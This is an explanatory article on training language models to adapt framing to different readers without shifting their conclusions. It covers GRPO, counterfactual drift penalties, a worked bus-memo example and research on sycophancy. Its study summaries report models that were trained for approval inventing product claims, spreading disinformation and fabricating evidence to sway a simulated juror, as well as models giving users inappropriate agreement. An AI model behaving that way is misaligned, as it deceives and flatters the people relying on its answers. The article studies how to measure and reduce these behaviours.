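# Rewarding audience-specific framing while holding the conclusion fixed

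## What does it mean to tailor a text without changing its conclusion?

Tailoring a text means writing one message differently for different readers. A health office may recommend the same vaccine to parents by writing about school attendance and to employers by writing about staffing. The *conclusion* of a text is its verdict or recommendation, including its stated confidence and conditions. The *framing* is the choice of values, examples, tone, vocabulary and order used to present that conclusion. The *audience* is the reader or group the text is for, whether a prompt describes that audience or a language model infers it.

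A model that adjusts its framing to an audience can also change its conclusion. Sometimes it should, because a diabetic reader and a healthy one need different advice about sugar. *Stance drift* is a change of conclusion caused by features of the audience that are irrelevant to the question. *Conclusion invariance* requires the conclusion to stay the same when only those features change.

Researchers were separating framing from content before the current generation of models. *ENTRUST* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan, 2021) rewrote arguments with more positive connotations, then used an entailment check (does one sentence follow from the other?) to keep the literal meaning the same. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) used a similar idea in training, with separate scores for how appropriate the new version was and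 how much of the original content it kept. Both systems start from a finished argument, but a model that answers a question for a particular reader has no original text to preserve. It produces the conclusion and the framing together, so a reward for pleasing the reader affects both.

### Rewards, judges and sycophancy

A *reward* is a number assigned to a model's reply during training, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The number often comes from a *reward model*, which learns from pairs of replies that people have ranked. It can also come from a *judge*, a language model prompted to grade a text against written criteria.

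The training method in most of the recent work is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt the model writes several replies; Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, used eight. Each reply gets a reward, and the method measures that reward against the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO makes replies with a positive A_i more likely and the others less likely. It compares replies to the same prompt but, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, never compares replies to different versions of a prompt. If two versions differ only in who is reading, GRPO can push the model towards different answers for the two readers, and no term in the calculation measures the difference.

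*Sycophancy* means changing a substantive judgment to match what the user seems to want. Because the user may be right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses something that called for correction or qualification. The researchers also tested whether a judge's criteria can teach sycophancy. They picked values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model with GRPO on rubrics that either stressed or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher under the rubrics that stressed them. The effect is modest, and randomly sampled values moved the rate in both directions, but a rubric for "suits its audience" could easily contain words like "supportiveness".

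Telling a model about its reader makes it somewhat more likely to agree inappropriately, even without further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the chat history that helps a model personalise its replies can also distort its answers to factual questions.

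### What happens when approval is the whole reward

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on audience approval in simulated markets for sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. In the sales task, the model was given a real product description and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, each a language model playing a persona with its own biography, gave their thoughts on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular pitch and trains the model to imitate the other. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the customers' thoughts.

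After training with text feedback, the Llama model's pitches beat the untrained version's 55.93% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Human participants chose the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. During the same training, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%. One pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

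The 14% sales figure is weaker evidence than it appears. El and Zou ran their misrepresentation check three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained models both scored 2.54%, so nearly all of the difference comes from the third. The abstract also pairs the 14% with a 6.3% sales gain that came from rejection fine-tuning rather than text feedback. The social media result is clearer. The Qwen model with text feedback won 57.51% of comparisons, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, with little variation between runs. But the Llama model's disinformation fell in the same task, from 7.78% to 5.53%, while its approval rose. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, while disinformation in the election task showed no average change. So training for approval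 often reduces accuracy, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience.

In El and Zou's experiment, the model wrote for all twenty customers at once and they voted together, so the results provide a good deal of evidence about approval and truth but cannot show a model telling two groups different things. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it varied how hard the audience was to convince. The model played a prosecutor in historical London trials and had to persuade a simulated juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence. The GRPO reward was essentially the change in the juror's belief. The trained model's games contained false information 73% of the time with a neutral juror and nearly always with a juror who began at a 10% belief in guilt. Invented claims rose from about one per game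 with the neutral juror to more than six with the skeptical one.

The prosecutor's role fixed the conclusion in that experiment, but the evidence still changed. Keeping the conclusion fixed is therefore only part of what an honest tailored text needs.

### A reward for a pair of replies

The remedy under study here rewards the model for two replies at once. Take a *counterfactual pair*, meaning two prompts that are identical except for the audience, a in one and b in the other, together with the model's replies y_a and y_b. The general form of the reward is

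R = ½[T(y_a, a) + T(y_b, b)] − λD(y_a, y_b)

T is the *tailoring score*, which measures how well a reply suits its own audience. A reward model, a judge or a panel of simulated readers could supply it. D is the *drift penalty*, which measures how far apart the two conclusions are, and λ is the weight that the penalty carries. There are three main proposals for computing D:

- A direct penalty compares the two replies as wholes, or compares the scores that a reward model gives them.
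- *Claim extraction* splits each reply into short standalone statements and looks for those that conflict or have no counterpart.
- A *blinded judge* reads each reply without knowing the audience and records its conclusion; D is the distance between the two records.

How large λ has to be follows from the formula. Suppose the model can write either a faithful pair or a drifting pair, and the drifting pair pleases its readers more. The faithful pair earns the higher reward only if

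λ × (D_drifting − D_faithful) > T_drifting − T_faithful

where each T is now the average over the two readers. If the drifting pair scores 0.9 for tailoring and the faithful pair 0.8, and D is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, any λ above 0.1 is enough. If D is the same for both pairs, the left side is zero and no value of λ helps. Turning up the weight cannot make up for a measure that misses the drift, which is why most of the difficulty lies in D.

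### The bus memo

We can compare the designs using a single invented example. A council asks a model whether it should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The model concludes that it should, with 70% confidence, based on six facts.

| In favour | Against |
|---|---|
| £4m lower running costs over 12 years | £3m more to buy |
| No exhaust fumes | A quarter less range in winter |
| Quieter night routes | Eight weeks of depot closure |

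The model writes one memo for a taxpayers' association and one for a clean-air group, and we assume the association would rather hear no and the clean-air group yes. Neither preference bears on whether the buses are a good purchase, so conclusion invariance applies, and both memos should recommend buying them, with 70% confidence. If the model told the clean-air group that the case was nearly certain, its conclusion would already be drifting, even if both memos recommended buying.

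Here are four pairs the model might write. All eight memos state all six facts correctly.

| Pair | Memo to the taxpayers' association | Memo to the clean-air group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful reframing | Recommends buying, at 70%. Opens with the money: £3m more now against £4m saved over 12 years. Then gives the other four facts their due. | Recommends buying, at 70%. Opens with fumes and night-time noise. Then gives the costs, the winter range and the depot closure their due. |
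| 2. Opposite recommendations | Recommends against buying, at 70%. | Recommends buying, at 70%. |
| 3. Slant by emphasis | Recommends buying, at 70%, in the last line. Spends a paragraph on each drawback and fits the three benefits into one clause. | Recommends buying, at 70%, in the first line. Spends a paragraph on each benefit and fits the three drawbacks into one clause. |
| 4. No commitment | Talks about value for money, finds "a case on both sides" and recommends nothing. | Talks about public health, finds "a case on both sides" and recommends nothing. |

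The reward should favour the behaviour in Pair 1. The association's version opens with what the association cares about, and the £1m net saving (before any discounting) is a real argument for that reader. Pair 2 is a clear case of stance drift, but a reward made of T alone would probably rank it at or near the top, since each group hears what it hoped to hear.

The other two pairs show what a penalty misses if it checks only whether the recommendations conflict. Such a penalty gives pairs 1, 3 and 4 a score of zero. But in pair 3 identical claims leave the two groups with opposite impressions, and in pair 4 the memos cannot conflict because neither states a conclusion, although the model has one and the council asked for it.

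### Which parts have been trained

Researchers have trained models on close relatives of both halves of the formula, mostly in separate experiments and for other purposes.

Jeong and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for rewriting Wikipedia passages in words that a language learner at a given level would know. A second reward checked that the sentences of the original and the rewrite entailed each other, and a third graded fluency. On English text, training raised the share of suitable vocabulary from 72.6% to 81.6% and the score for preserved meaning from 75.3 to 80.8. In *RephQA* (2025), where the reward covered only readability, GRPO made answers to public-health questions much easier to read but often less accurate. These results suggest that fit to a reader and fidelity can improve together if the reward covers both. However, the simplification model's output could be checked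 against a source text, and a bus memo has no source text to check against.

For D, Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. Where the difference was irrelevant to the task, they used a penalty to train the model to give both versions replies of equal quality. The penalty narrowed the differences between groups, which ordinary reinforcement learning had widened, and preserved overall quality. They used no tailoring reward, and these prompts didn't need one because the best reply is much the same for everyone. The bus memo, by contrast, needs two visibly different texts with the same conclusion.

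Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used GRPO with two judges, one for political balance and one for helpfulness. Their measure of even treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and their measure of helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. They varied the topic, for instance socialism against capitalism, but not the reader, and consistency across topics may not carry over to consistency across readers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model that, after training, changed its moral verdict 6.6% of the time when the options were reordered, down from 14.3%. But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, 44.0% compared with 45.3%.

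The formula "reward minus λ times a penalty" has also been tested. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each manipulative or deceptive tactic that a judge found in the prosecutor's arguments. With the smaller of their two main models, this cut the number of tactics by 56.7% but made the arguments somewhat less persuasive, and it reduced coercion more effectively than distortion of the facts. *RELATE* (2026) similarly combines a reward for the predicted sales response to an advertisement with a penalty for factual errors. Both penalties assess one text at a time, so neither would detect a contradiction between two memos that are each acceptable alone.

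*Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) comes closest to the full design. Islam's model wrote persuasive messages about climate change and vaccination for readers who differed in age or gender. A larger model revised the drafts, a filter kept the revisions that narrowed differences in framing without losing the personal fit, and the smaller model trained on those revisions. In the climate messages, one version of the method cut the gap in formality between texts for men and for women from 0.0713 to 0.0069, while the personalisation score fell only slightly, from 0.9536 to 0.9469. In the vaccination messages, the same version widened a different gap, in persuasive style. Every prompt specified which side to argue, so the model had no conclusion of its own that tailoring could change. The filter also selected against differences in framing, some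 of which a tailoring reward should preserve.

Searches have found no training run that combines a tailoring reward with a penalty on stance drift, though one may exist under another name or inside a company. On the published evidence, R as a whole is a proposal, as is using claim extraction or a blinded judge to supply D alongside T.

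## Which differences between audiences may change the answer?

Anyone who builds a drift penalty must first decide what counts as drift, which means separating the conclusion into its four parts. In the bus memo, the *verdict* is that electric buses are worth buying, and the *confidence* is 70%. The *conditions* are what must be true for the verdict to hold, for example that the buses can keep to the winter timetable with a quarter less range. The *recommended action* is what somebody should do as a result.

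The verdict, confidence and conditions should be the same for any two readers whose circumstances do not affect the answer. Conditions are the easiest of the three to leave out. Suppose the association's memo recommends buying once the council has redrawn the winter timetable, while the clean-air group's memo recommends buying without that condition. The two groups have received different advice, even though both memos recommend the purchase with 70% confidence.

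The recommended action can vary more, because different readers can do different things. A health office can advise parents to book a vaccination and employers to give staff time off for one, basing both recommendations on the same verdict. In the bus memo, though, the council makes the decision, so the recommended action should not vary either.

### Wishes and relevant facts

A description of an audience usually mixes what the readers would like to hear with facts that bear on the answer. A patient's penicillin allergy should change the prescription. The same patient's hope that nothing is seriously wrong should change only how the doctor breaks the news. If q is the question, f the relevant facts about the reader and w the reader's wishes, then conclusion invariance requires

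C(q, f, w) = C(q, f, w′)

for any two sets of wishes w and w′, where C is the conclusion. There is no such requirement for f. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the equation really compares how often each conclusion appears.

Demir and colleagues define invariance similarly but hold much more fixed: a reply's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Fixing the tone as well would be too strict for the bus memo.

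Whether a preference is a relevant fact depends on the exact question. If someone is choosing between two job offers, their liking for predictable hours helps determine which offer is better. The clean-air group's priorities are relevant to whether the group should campaign for the buses, but not to whether the council should buy them. A model could exploit this difference by changing the question without saying so. "Given your priorities, you should oppose the purchase" may be sound advice to the taxpayers' association, but it doesn't answer the council's question. A fair comparison therefore has to keep both the question and the facts the same.

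### Who decides what is relevant?

Demir and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, had to settle this for each of their race and gender pairs. They used three labels:

| Label | What the two replies should do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give the same advice, in the same depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or a white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Differ, because the attribute changes what a correct answer contains | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
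| Agnostic | Either differ or stay the same, since both are reasonable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair is dependent if the attribute makes one version of the prompt factually impossible, calls for a different list of people, changes a health or risk assessment, or affects which resources are available. A language model assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers developed with experts. The policy leans towards invariance by treating positively framed requests as invariant by default and requiring the model to cite the specific content that should differ whenever it labels a pair dependent.

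The researchers concede that the labels encode "contestable normative claims" about when a person's demographics should change a reply. To avoid presenting the labels as ground truth, they plan to release the pairs without their grading rubrics or training and test split. In one sample pair, a white user and a Black user each ask how to reach a long-term savings goal, and a trained model points only the Black user to workshops run by Black-led banks, charities and churches. Under an invariant label, that difference is a fault. But someone could defend the referral as a useful resource, which is one of the policy's reasons for labeling a pair dependent.

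The researchers graded replies to the agnostic pairs twice, once as if the replies should match and once as if they should use the demographic information. Models trained with a penalty on the invariant pairs beat ordinary GRPO under both rubrics, so the choice of label for the agnostic pairs did not change which training method looked better. This is reassuring about borderline cases, but it does not show whether the 1,737 invariant labels are right.

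Audiences would be harder to label than race or gender because they differ in more ways. The bus memo's two readers form an invariant pair. If the second reader were a neighbouring council with long rural routes, asking about its own fleet, the loss of winter range could reverse the verdict, making the pair dependent. It would be better to label each part of the conclusion separately than to give each pair one label, since the vaccine example needs an invariant verdict and a dependent action.

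A different approach is to judge the reply instead of labelling the prompt in advance. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering view of themselves.
2. The reply shifts towards that cue. A change of tone alone does not count.
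3. The shift makes the reply less sound, for instance by overstating certainty, leaving a false premise alone or omitting a relevant alternative.

The rule would catch changes in confidence and conditions that a check on the verdict would miss, and it lets a model change its mind when a user offers good evidence. But a grader still has to judge what a sound reply would have contained, and the researchers have so far tried the rule on only 48 items.

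### What OpenAI allows to vary with the user

Companies that train models have to draw this line too. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance because the way a model answers should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. It kept a firmer rule on objectivity, which lets users and developers explicitly ask for a particular perspective but says the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The document also uses the job-offer case above as an example. The model may use priorities the person has mentioned before, as long as it makes those assumptions visible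 and lets the person correct them.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far courts defer to government agencies. The good reply gives both the supporters' and the critics' views, while the bad one opens by saying that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that users get both sides unless they have explicitly requested a partisan angle, and should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. This is close to a counterfactual test that compares the personalised answer with one written for no particular audience.

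The rule covers slant as well as conclusions, so the bad reply can break it without containing a false claim or a recommendation. This leaves some doubt about ordinary tailoring, because opening the association's memo with money also depends on a guess about what its members care about. But the council asked for a memo suited to each group, which makes that case easier than one where the model inferred the audience itself.

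In another of the document's examples, the user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation in the context mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy to the order. The document treats it as a mistake to ignore the allergy or to add the note without asking. So even when a fact is relevant, the model may need the user's permission to act on it.

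Many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases, as thezvi objects. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI sets out principles and rules.

### Changing the tone and keeping the verdict

A rule that frees the framing and fixes the conclusion is useful only if a text can satisfy both halves. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, looked for evidence in moral advice. By *receptiveness* they mean language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, and they distinguish it from *deference*, where the judgment itself moves towards the user. Their illustration is a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise rate poorly:

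| | Keeps its judgment | Defers to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Receptive** | Understands why the user likes the poem, but sees important flaws | Understands why the user likes the poem, and finds it excellent |
| **Dismissive** | Calls the poem bad and the user wrong to like it | Says only that it likes the poem |

A good tailoring reward would favour replies in the top left-hand cell, but common measures of sycophancy penalise them. Isley and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept those whose top-ranked comment said the poster was. They scored the comments, and replies from four language models, for receptiveness and sycophancy. The receptiveness score combined ten features, such as acknowledging the other person's view, hedging and hostility, with weights chosen to predict human ratings of 2,860 other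 texts. The sycophancy score counted four signs used in earlier research: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and positivity. Among replies that told the poster they were in the wrong, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64.

Receptiveness and sycophancy could be correlated only because sycophantic writers also happen to be receptive. To test whether receptiveness itself raises sycophancy scores, the researchers had a model rewrite the human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. Receptiveness rose by 1.50 standard deviations, and 97.9% of the rewrites kept the verdict. Sycophancy scores still rose sharply, and almost every rewrite counted as validating or as more positive than the original.

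This is good evidence that a writer can change the framing and keep the verdict, but it is also a reason to avoid crude penalties. If we subtracted such a sycophancy score from the reward, the bus memo would lose marks for acknowledging that taxpayers have reason to worry about a £3m outlay, even though this doesn't weaken its conclusion about whether to buy. A penalty on every difference in tone between the two memos would have the same problem.

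Readers also tend to like the receptive wording that the score penalises. In a preregistered experiment, 200 people each read five of the posts, with an original reply and a more receptive version side by side. Both replies told the asker that they were in the wrong. Participants rated the more receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and thought the asker would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who agreed that the asker was in the wrong rated the rewrites 1.66 points higher, so sympathy with the asker does not explain the preference.

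For replies originally written by a model, the gain was only 0.13 points. Those replies were already much more receptive than the human comments, so rewriting may add little when a model is already polite. The participants were also judging advice to somebody else, and the rewrites may have been more fluent as well as more receptive.

The 97.9% figure also doesn't account for changes in confidence. The model that checked the rewrites counted a softened "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict and ignored differences in hedging, but hedging raises the receptiveness score. A rewrite could therefore score as more receptive partly by sounding less sure, and still pass. In the bus memo, for example, "70%" could become a vague "on balance". The experiment shows that the verdict can stay the same when the framing changes, but not how often the confidence does.

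Isley and colleagues also measured deference with pairs of prompts. They gave each model the same conflict twice, once in the poster's voice and once as a neutral third-person account, and recorded which reply blamed the poster more. A score of 0.5 means that the poster's voice made no difference on average, and a higher score means that the model was more lenient when replying to the poster. The open-weight Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Three leading models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although some were far more receptive than others. So models that are about equally independent can sound very different, at least when the only cue is who tells the story.

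### Why training can still move both

Keeping tone and judgment apart is harder when the model has to learn the tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, collected real conversations and rewrote the model's replies to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies. On questions with checkable answers, the trained models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the original models', and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average.)

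To check whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which scored lower on the knowledge test. The most likely cause of the damage is therefore warmth itself, or something that accompanied it in the rewritten replies.

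The most important result here is that the loss of accuracy depended on who was asking. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The question and its correct answer stayed the same, so training for a single friendly tone had made the models' accuracy more sensitive to irrelevant features of the user, which is very close to stance drift.

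The findings on rewritten comments and warm models are compatible, because a rewriter is given a verdict and told to keep it, while a warm model has to reach a verdict and express it at the same time. Instructions alone can cause the problem. When Isley and colleagues told two models to be more receptive, the models' judgments moved towards the user. Having the models settle on a judgment first largely prevented this. Ibrahim and colleagues' training didn't reward accuracy or penalise drift, so it indicates what a tailoring score might do by itself, but not whether a well-designed D would prevent the damage.

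Tone and judgment do not always move in the same direction, however. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of users, covering such things as age, education and personality. A judge compared the replies with replies written without a description. Personalised replies generally offered more emotional validation. But what happened to the substance depended on the model's role:

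- In personal advice, the models accepted the user's way of seeing the problem less often.
- In moral judgments, they assigned responsibility much as before.
- In debates, they became more open to the user's position. Over ten rounds, one model abandoned its own position significantly more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience than when the challenges were generic.

The advice result does not show that the conclusion stays the same across audiences, although it looks reassuring. The models challenged users by offering a new diagnosis of the problem based on the users' traits, which the researchers had assigned at random. A reply can therefore challenge a user's beliefs and still vary with the user's traits. Whether that variation is drift depends on whether the traits are relevant to the problem.

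### When the reader is also a source

Readers can also supply evidence. Suppose the taxpayers' association sends the council a quotation showing that the depot's new electricity connection will cost £2m. The £1m net saving becomes a £1m loss, and the model should reconsider its conclusion in both memos. A fact about one reader can justify a different answer for that reader alone, but the quotation is evidence about the buses and applies to everyone. A counterfactual pair should therefore include it in both prompts. If only one prompt contains it, a penalty on differences between the two conclusions would punish the model for using it.

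Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much factual sycophancy is an error in this useful process. They say a model that gives in to a user's false claim is treating the claim as evidence and giving it too much weight. Bayes' rule gives the right weight. Confidence of 70% that the buses were a good purchase is odds of 7 to 3. If the association would object either way, its objection carries no information and the odds should not change. If it were twice as likely to object to a bad purchase as to a good one, the odds should fall to 7 to 6, or about 54%. A model that drops to 54% in the first case has given the objection too much weight, even if it has no tendency to please people.

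Shapira and colleagues tested the idea by adding a claim supporting a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that four leading models could answer correctly, and varying who made the claim. The models followed it more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, and their tendency to follow it increased with the source's stated accuracy. But an unsupported claim from a user moved the models more than the same claim from a neutral third party.

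The researchers then varied whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This suggests that the models were responding to the user more as a source of information than as an audience. But in both conditions the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to seek approval. The questions also had definite answers, so the result may not apply to a recommendation like the bus memo, where the model can please a reader without stating anything false.

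If sycophancy and useful updating share a cause, reducing sycophancy may also reduce useful updating. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, and half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Some of that contrast may reflect how firmly each model holds its first answer. But within a single model, instructions against sycophancy also made it less likely to follow reliable sources, even when the instructions mentioned only the user. Removing a small set of the weights that support sycophancy in open models had a similar side effect. Training with a drift penalty only on pairs where the conclusion should stay the same could also make a model less responsive to good reasons for changing its answer. The training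 data therefore also needs cases where something the reader says should change the conclusion.

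## How does a penalty on differences between audiences work?

Once someone decides that two audiences should get the same conclusion, the prompts for those audiences can be used as a pair in training. A direct penalty compares the two replies without first splitting them into claims.

### One training step

Each step of training has four parts:

1. Build the pair. The two bus memo prompts contain the same question and the same six facts, and differ only in naming the taxpayers' association or the clean-air group.
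2. Sample several replies to each prompt. Demir and colleagues sampled 16.
3. Score each reply for its own audience, and measure how far its conclusion lies from the conclusions of the replies to the other prompt.
4. Combine the two numbers into one reward and run the usual GRPO update, which standardises the rewards within each group of replies.

No reply has a natural partner in the other group, so the comparison has to run against all of them. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, does this for paraphrases of a single question. Each reply earns its average similarity to the replies sampled for the other wordings. For audiences, the reward for a reply y_i written for audience a would be

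r_i = ½T(y_i, a) − λD̄_i

where D̄_i is the average of D between y_i and every reply to the other prompt. This is the pair reward R averaged over all possible partners. The partners' own tailoring scores add the same amount to every r_i, so they disappear when the rewards are standardised.

Suppose the model writes four memos for each group. All four memos for the clean-air group recommend buying the buses. Two of the memos for the association recommend buying them and two recommend against it, and the association prefers the two that recommend against. Let D be 1 when two verdicts differ and 0 when they match, and let λ be 0.2.

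| Memos to the association | T | D̄ | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Standardised, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that recommend buying | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | +1 |
| Two that recommend against | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −1 |

Without the penalty, the signs in the last column would be reversed, and the model would learn to tell the association not to buy. The penalty has no effect on the clean-air memos. Each of them disagrees with half of the association's memos, so D̄ is 0.5 for all four, and standardising cancels any penalty shared by the whole group.

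Because of that cancellation, the penalty has no effect once the drift is complete. If all four of the association's memos opposed the purchase and all four clean-air memos supported it, D̄ would be 1 for every memo and the penalty would cancel out. GRPO can only choose among the replies it has sampled, so the penalty has to act while the model still writes a faithful memo some of the time.

D also rewards agreement on any verdict, right or wrong. If the association's memos all opposed the purchase while the clean-air memos were split, the penalty would favour the clean-air memos that also opposed it. The Capital One paper acknowledges that a model can be consistent by repeating the same wrong or generic answer, and it adds a reward for accuracy where a correct answer exists. With that reward, training made two small models more consistent across paraphrases and kept or improved their accuracy.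 The bus memo can't be scored this way because it has no known correct answer.

The choice of similarity measure matters more when comparing replies to different audiences than when comparing replies to paraphrases. The Capital One researchers mostly used BLEU, which counts overlapping runs of words. It takes little compute, which helps when five paraphrases with six replies each need 720 comparisons per question. But two memos that faithfully give the same conclusion to different readers share few phrases, while "the council should buy" and "the council should not buy" share nearly all of theirs. BLEU would therefore penalise tailoring to the reader but barely penalise a changed conclusion.

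### Why ordinary GRPO leaves the difference alone

GRPO standardises within each prompt for a good reason, which lies in how reward models learn. Most of them train on pairs of replies to one prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Only that difference counts. Adding 5 to every score under one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in training puts two prompts on a common scale. A score of 8 for the association's memo and 6 for the clean-air memo does not show that the association got the better memo. By subtracting each group's mean, GRPO discards the arbitrary level and keeps the ranking within the group.

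But GRPO never compares rankings across prompts. If the reward model ranks opposition first for the association and support first for the clean-air group, GRPO reinforces both preferences. Demir and colleagues found that their own reward model favoured content fitted to the group named in the prompt.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues state their target as an equation. For prompts x and x′ that differ only in an irrelevant attribute, and for every behaviour h,

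p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

where Y is the model's reply and H extracts everything that should stay the same, from its conclusions to its tone. Nobody has a general procedure for computing H from free text, so the researchers tried four substitutes.

*Response matching* compares the model's word choices directly. It feeds the model the same partial reply under each prompt and measures how far the two predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) differ:

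L = L_GRPO + λ_JSD × average over tokens of JS(q_t, q_t′)

Here L is the loss that training minimises, q_t and q_t′ are the two predictions, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The weight λ_JSD was 0.1. This term penalises harmless differences such as a changed pronoun. In the bus memo, it would also penalise opening with money for one reader and with exhaust fumes for the other.

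*Reward symmetrization* scores a single reply under both prompts and averages the results:

r_pair = ½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

The function τ swaps the demographic words in a prompt, so that "the female patient" becomes "the male patient" and "she" becomes "he". Averaging a reply's scores under the original and swapped prompts reduces the credit for a reply that scores well only under its own prompt. But the average does not penalise unequal scores. A reply that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

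*Reward expectation matching* compares the average scores of the two groups of replies, μ and μ′, and minimises

½(μ − μ′)²

GRPO needs a reward for each reply, not one number for the pair, so the researchers worked out what each reply contributes to the gap. The new reward for a reply to x is

standardised reward − α(r̄₋ᵢ − r̄′)(r_i − r̄₋ᵢ)

where r̄′ is the average score in the other group and r̄₋ᵢ is the average in the reply's own group, leaving out the reply itself. Leaving it out stops a reply from influencing both the estimated gap and its own weight in closing it. In the higher-scoring group, this correction takes reward away from the best replies. In the lower-scoring group, it adds reward to the best replies. Because the correction differs from reply to reply, and enters after the standardising, it does not cancel as a shared penalty would.

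The weakness is the missing common scale, since μ and μ′ come from different prompts. *Transformed reward expectation matching* deals with this by making each comparison under one prompt:

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

E is the average over sampled replies. If x names a woman and x′ a man, the first bracket compares the score of the woman's own replies with the score the man's replies would get after the words are swapped. Any bonus the reward model attaches to x affects both terms in that bracket and cancels.

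### What the training achieved

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. The resulting model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained five versions of it for 1,000 steps each, one with ordinary GRPO and one with each objective. They trained all five only on the race and gender pairs labelled invariant, and held out a quarter of the data for testing in each run.

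Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. The trained model had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, which tests yes-or-no decisions about people who differ only in their demographics, and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three judge models graded its free-text replies lowest on all four criteria: unchanged substance, equal assumptions about ability, steady tone, and no uninvited remarks about race or gender. The four objectives produced about the same general quality as ordinary GRPO, with less bias. The judges scored the transformed version highest.

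Each method left its own kind of fault in the replies:

| Training | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Stereotypes, changed advice and tone, and claims dressed up as research findings |
| Response matching | Short demographic phrases inserted into overlapping replies, which start alike and then drift apart |
| Reward symmetrization | Whole paragraphs of uninvited comment on race or gender |
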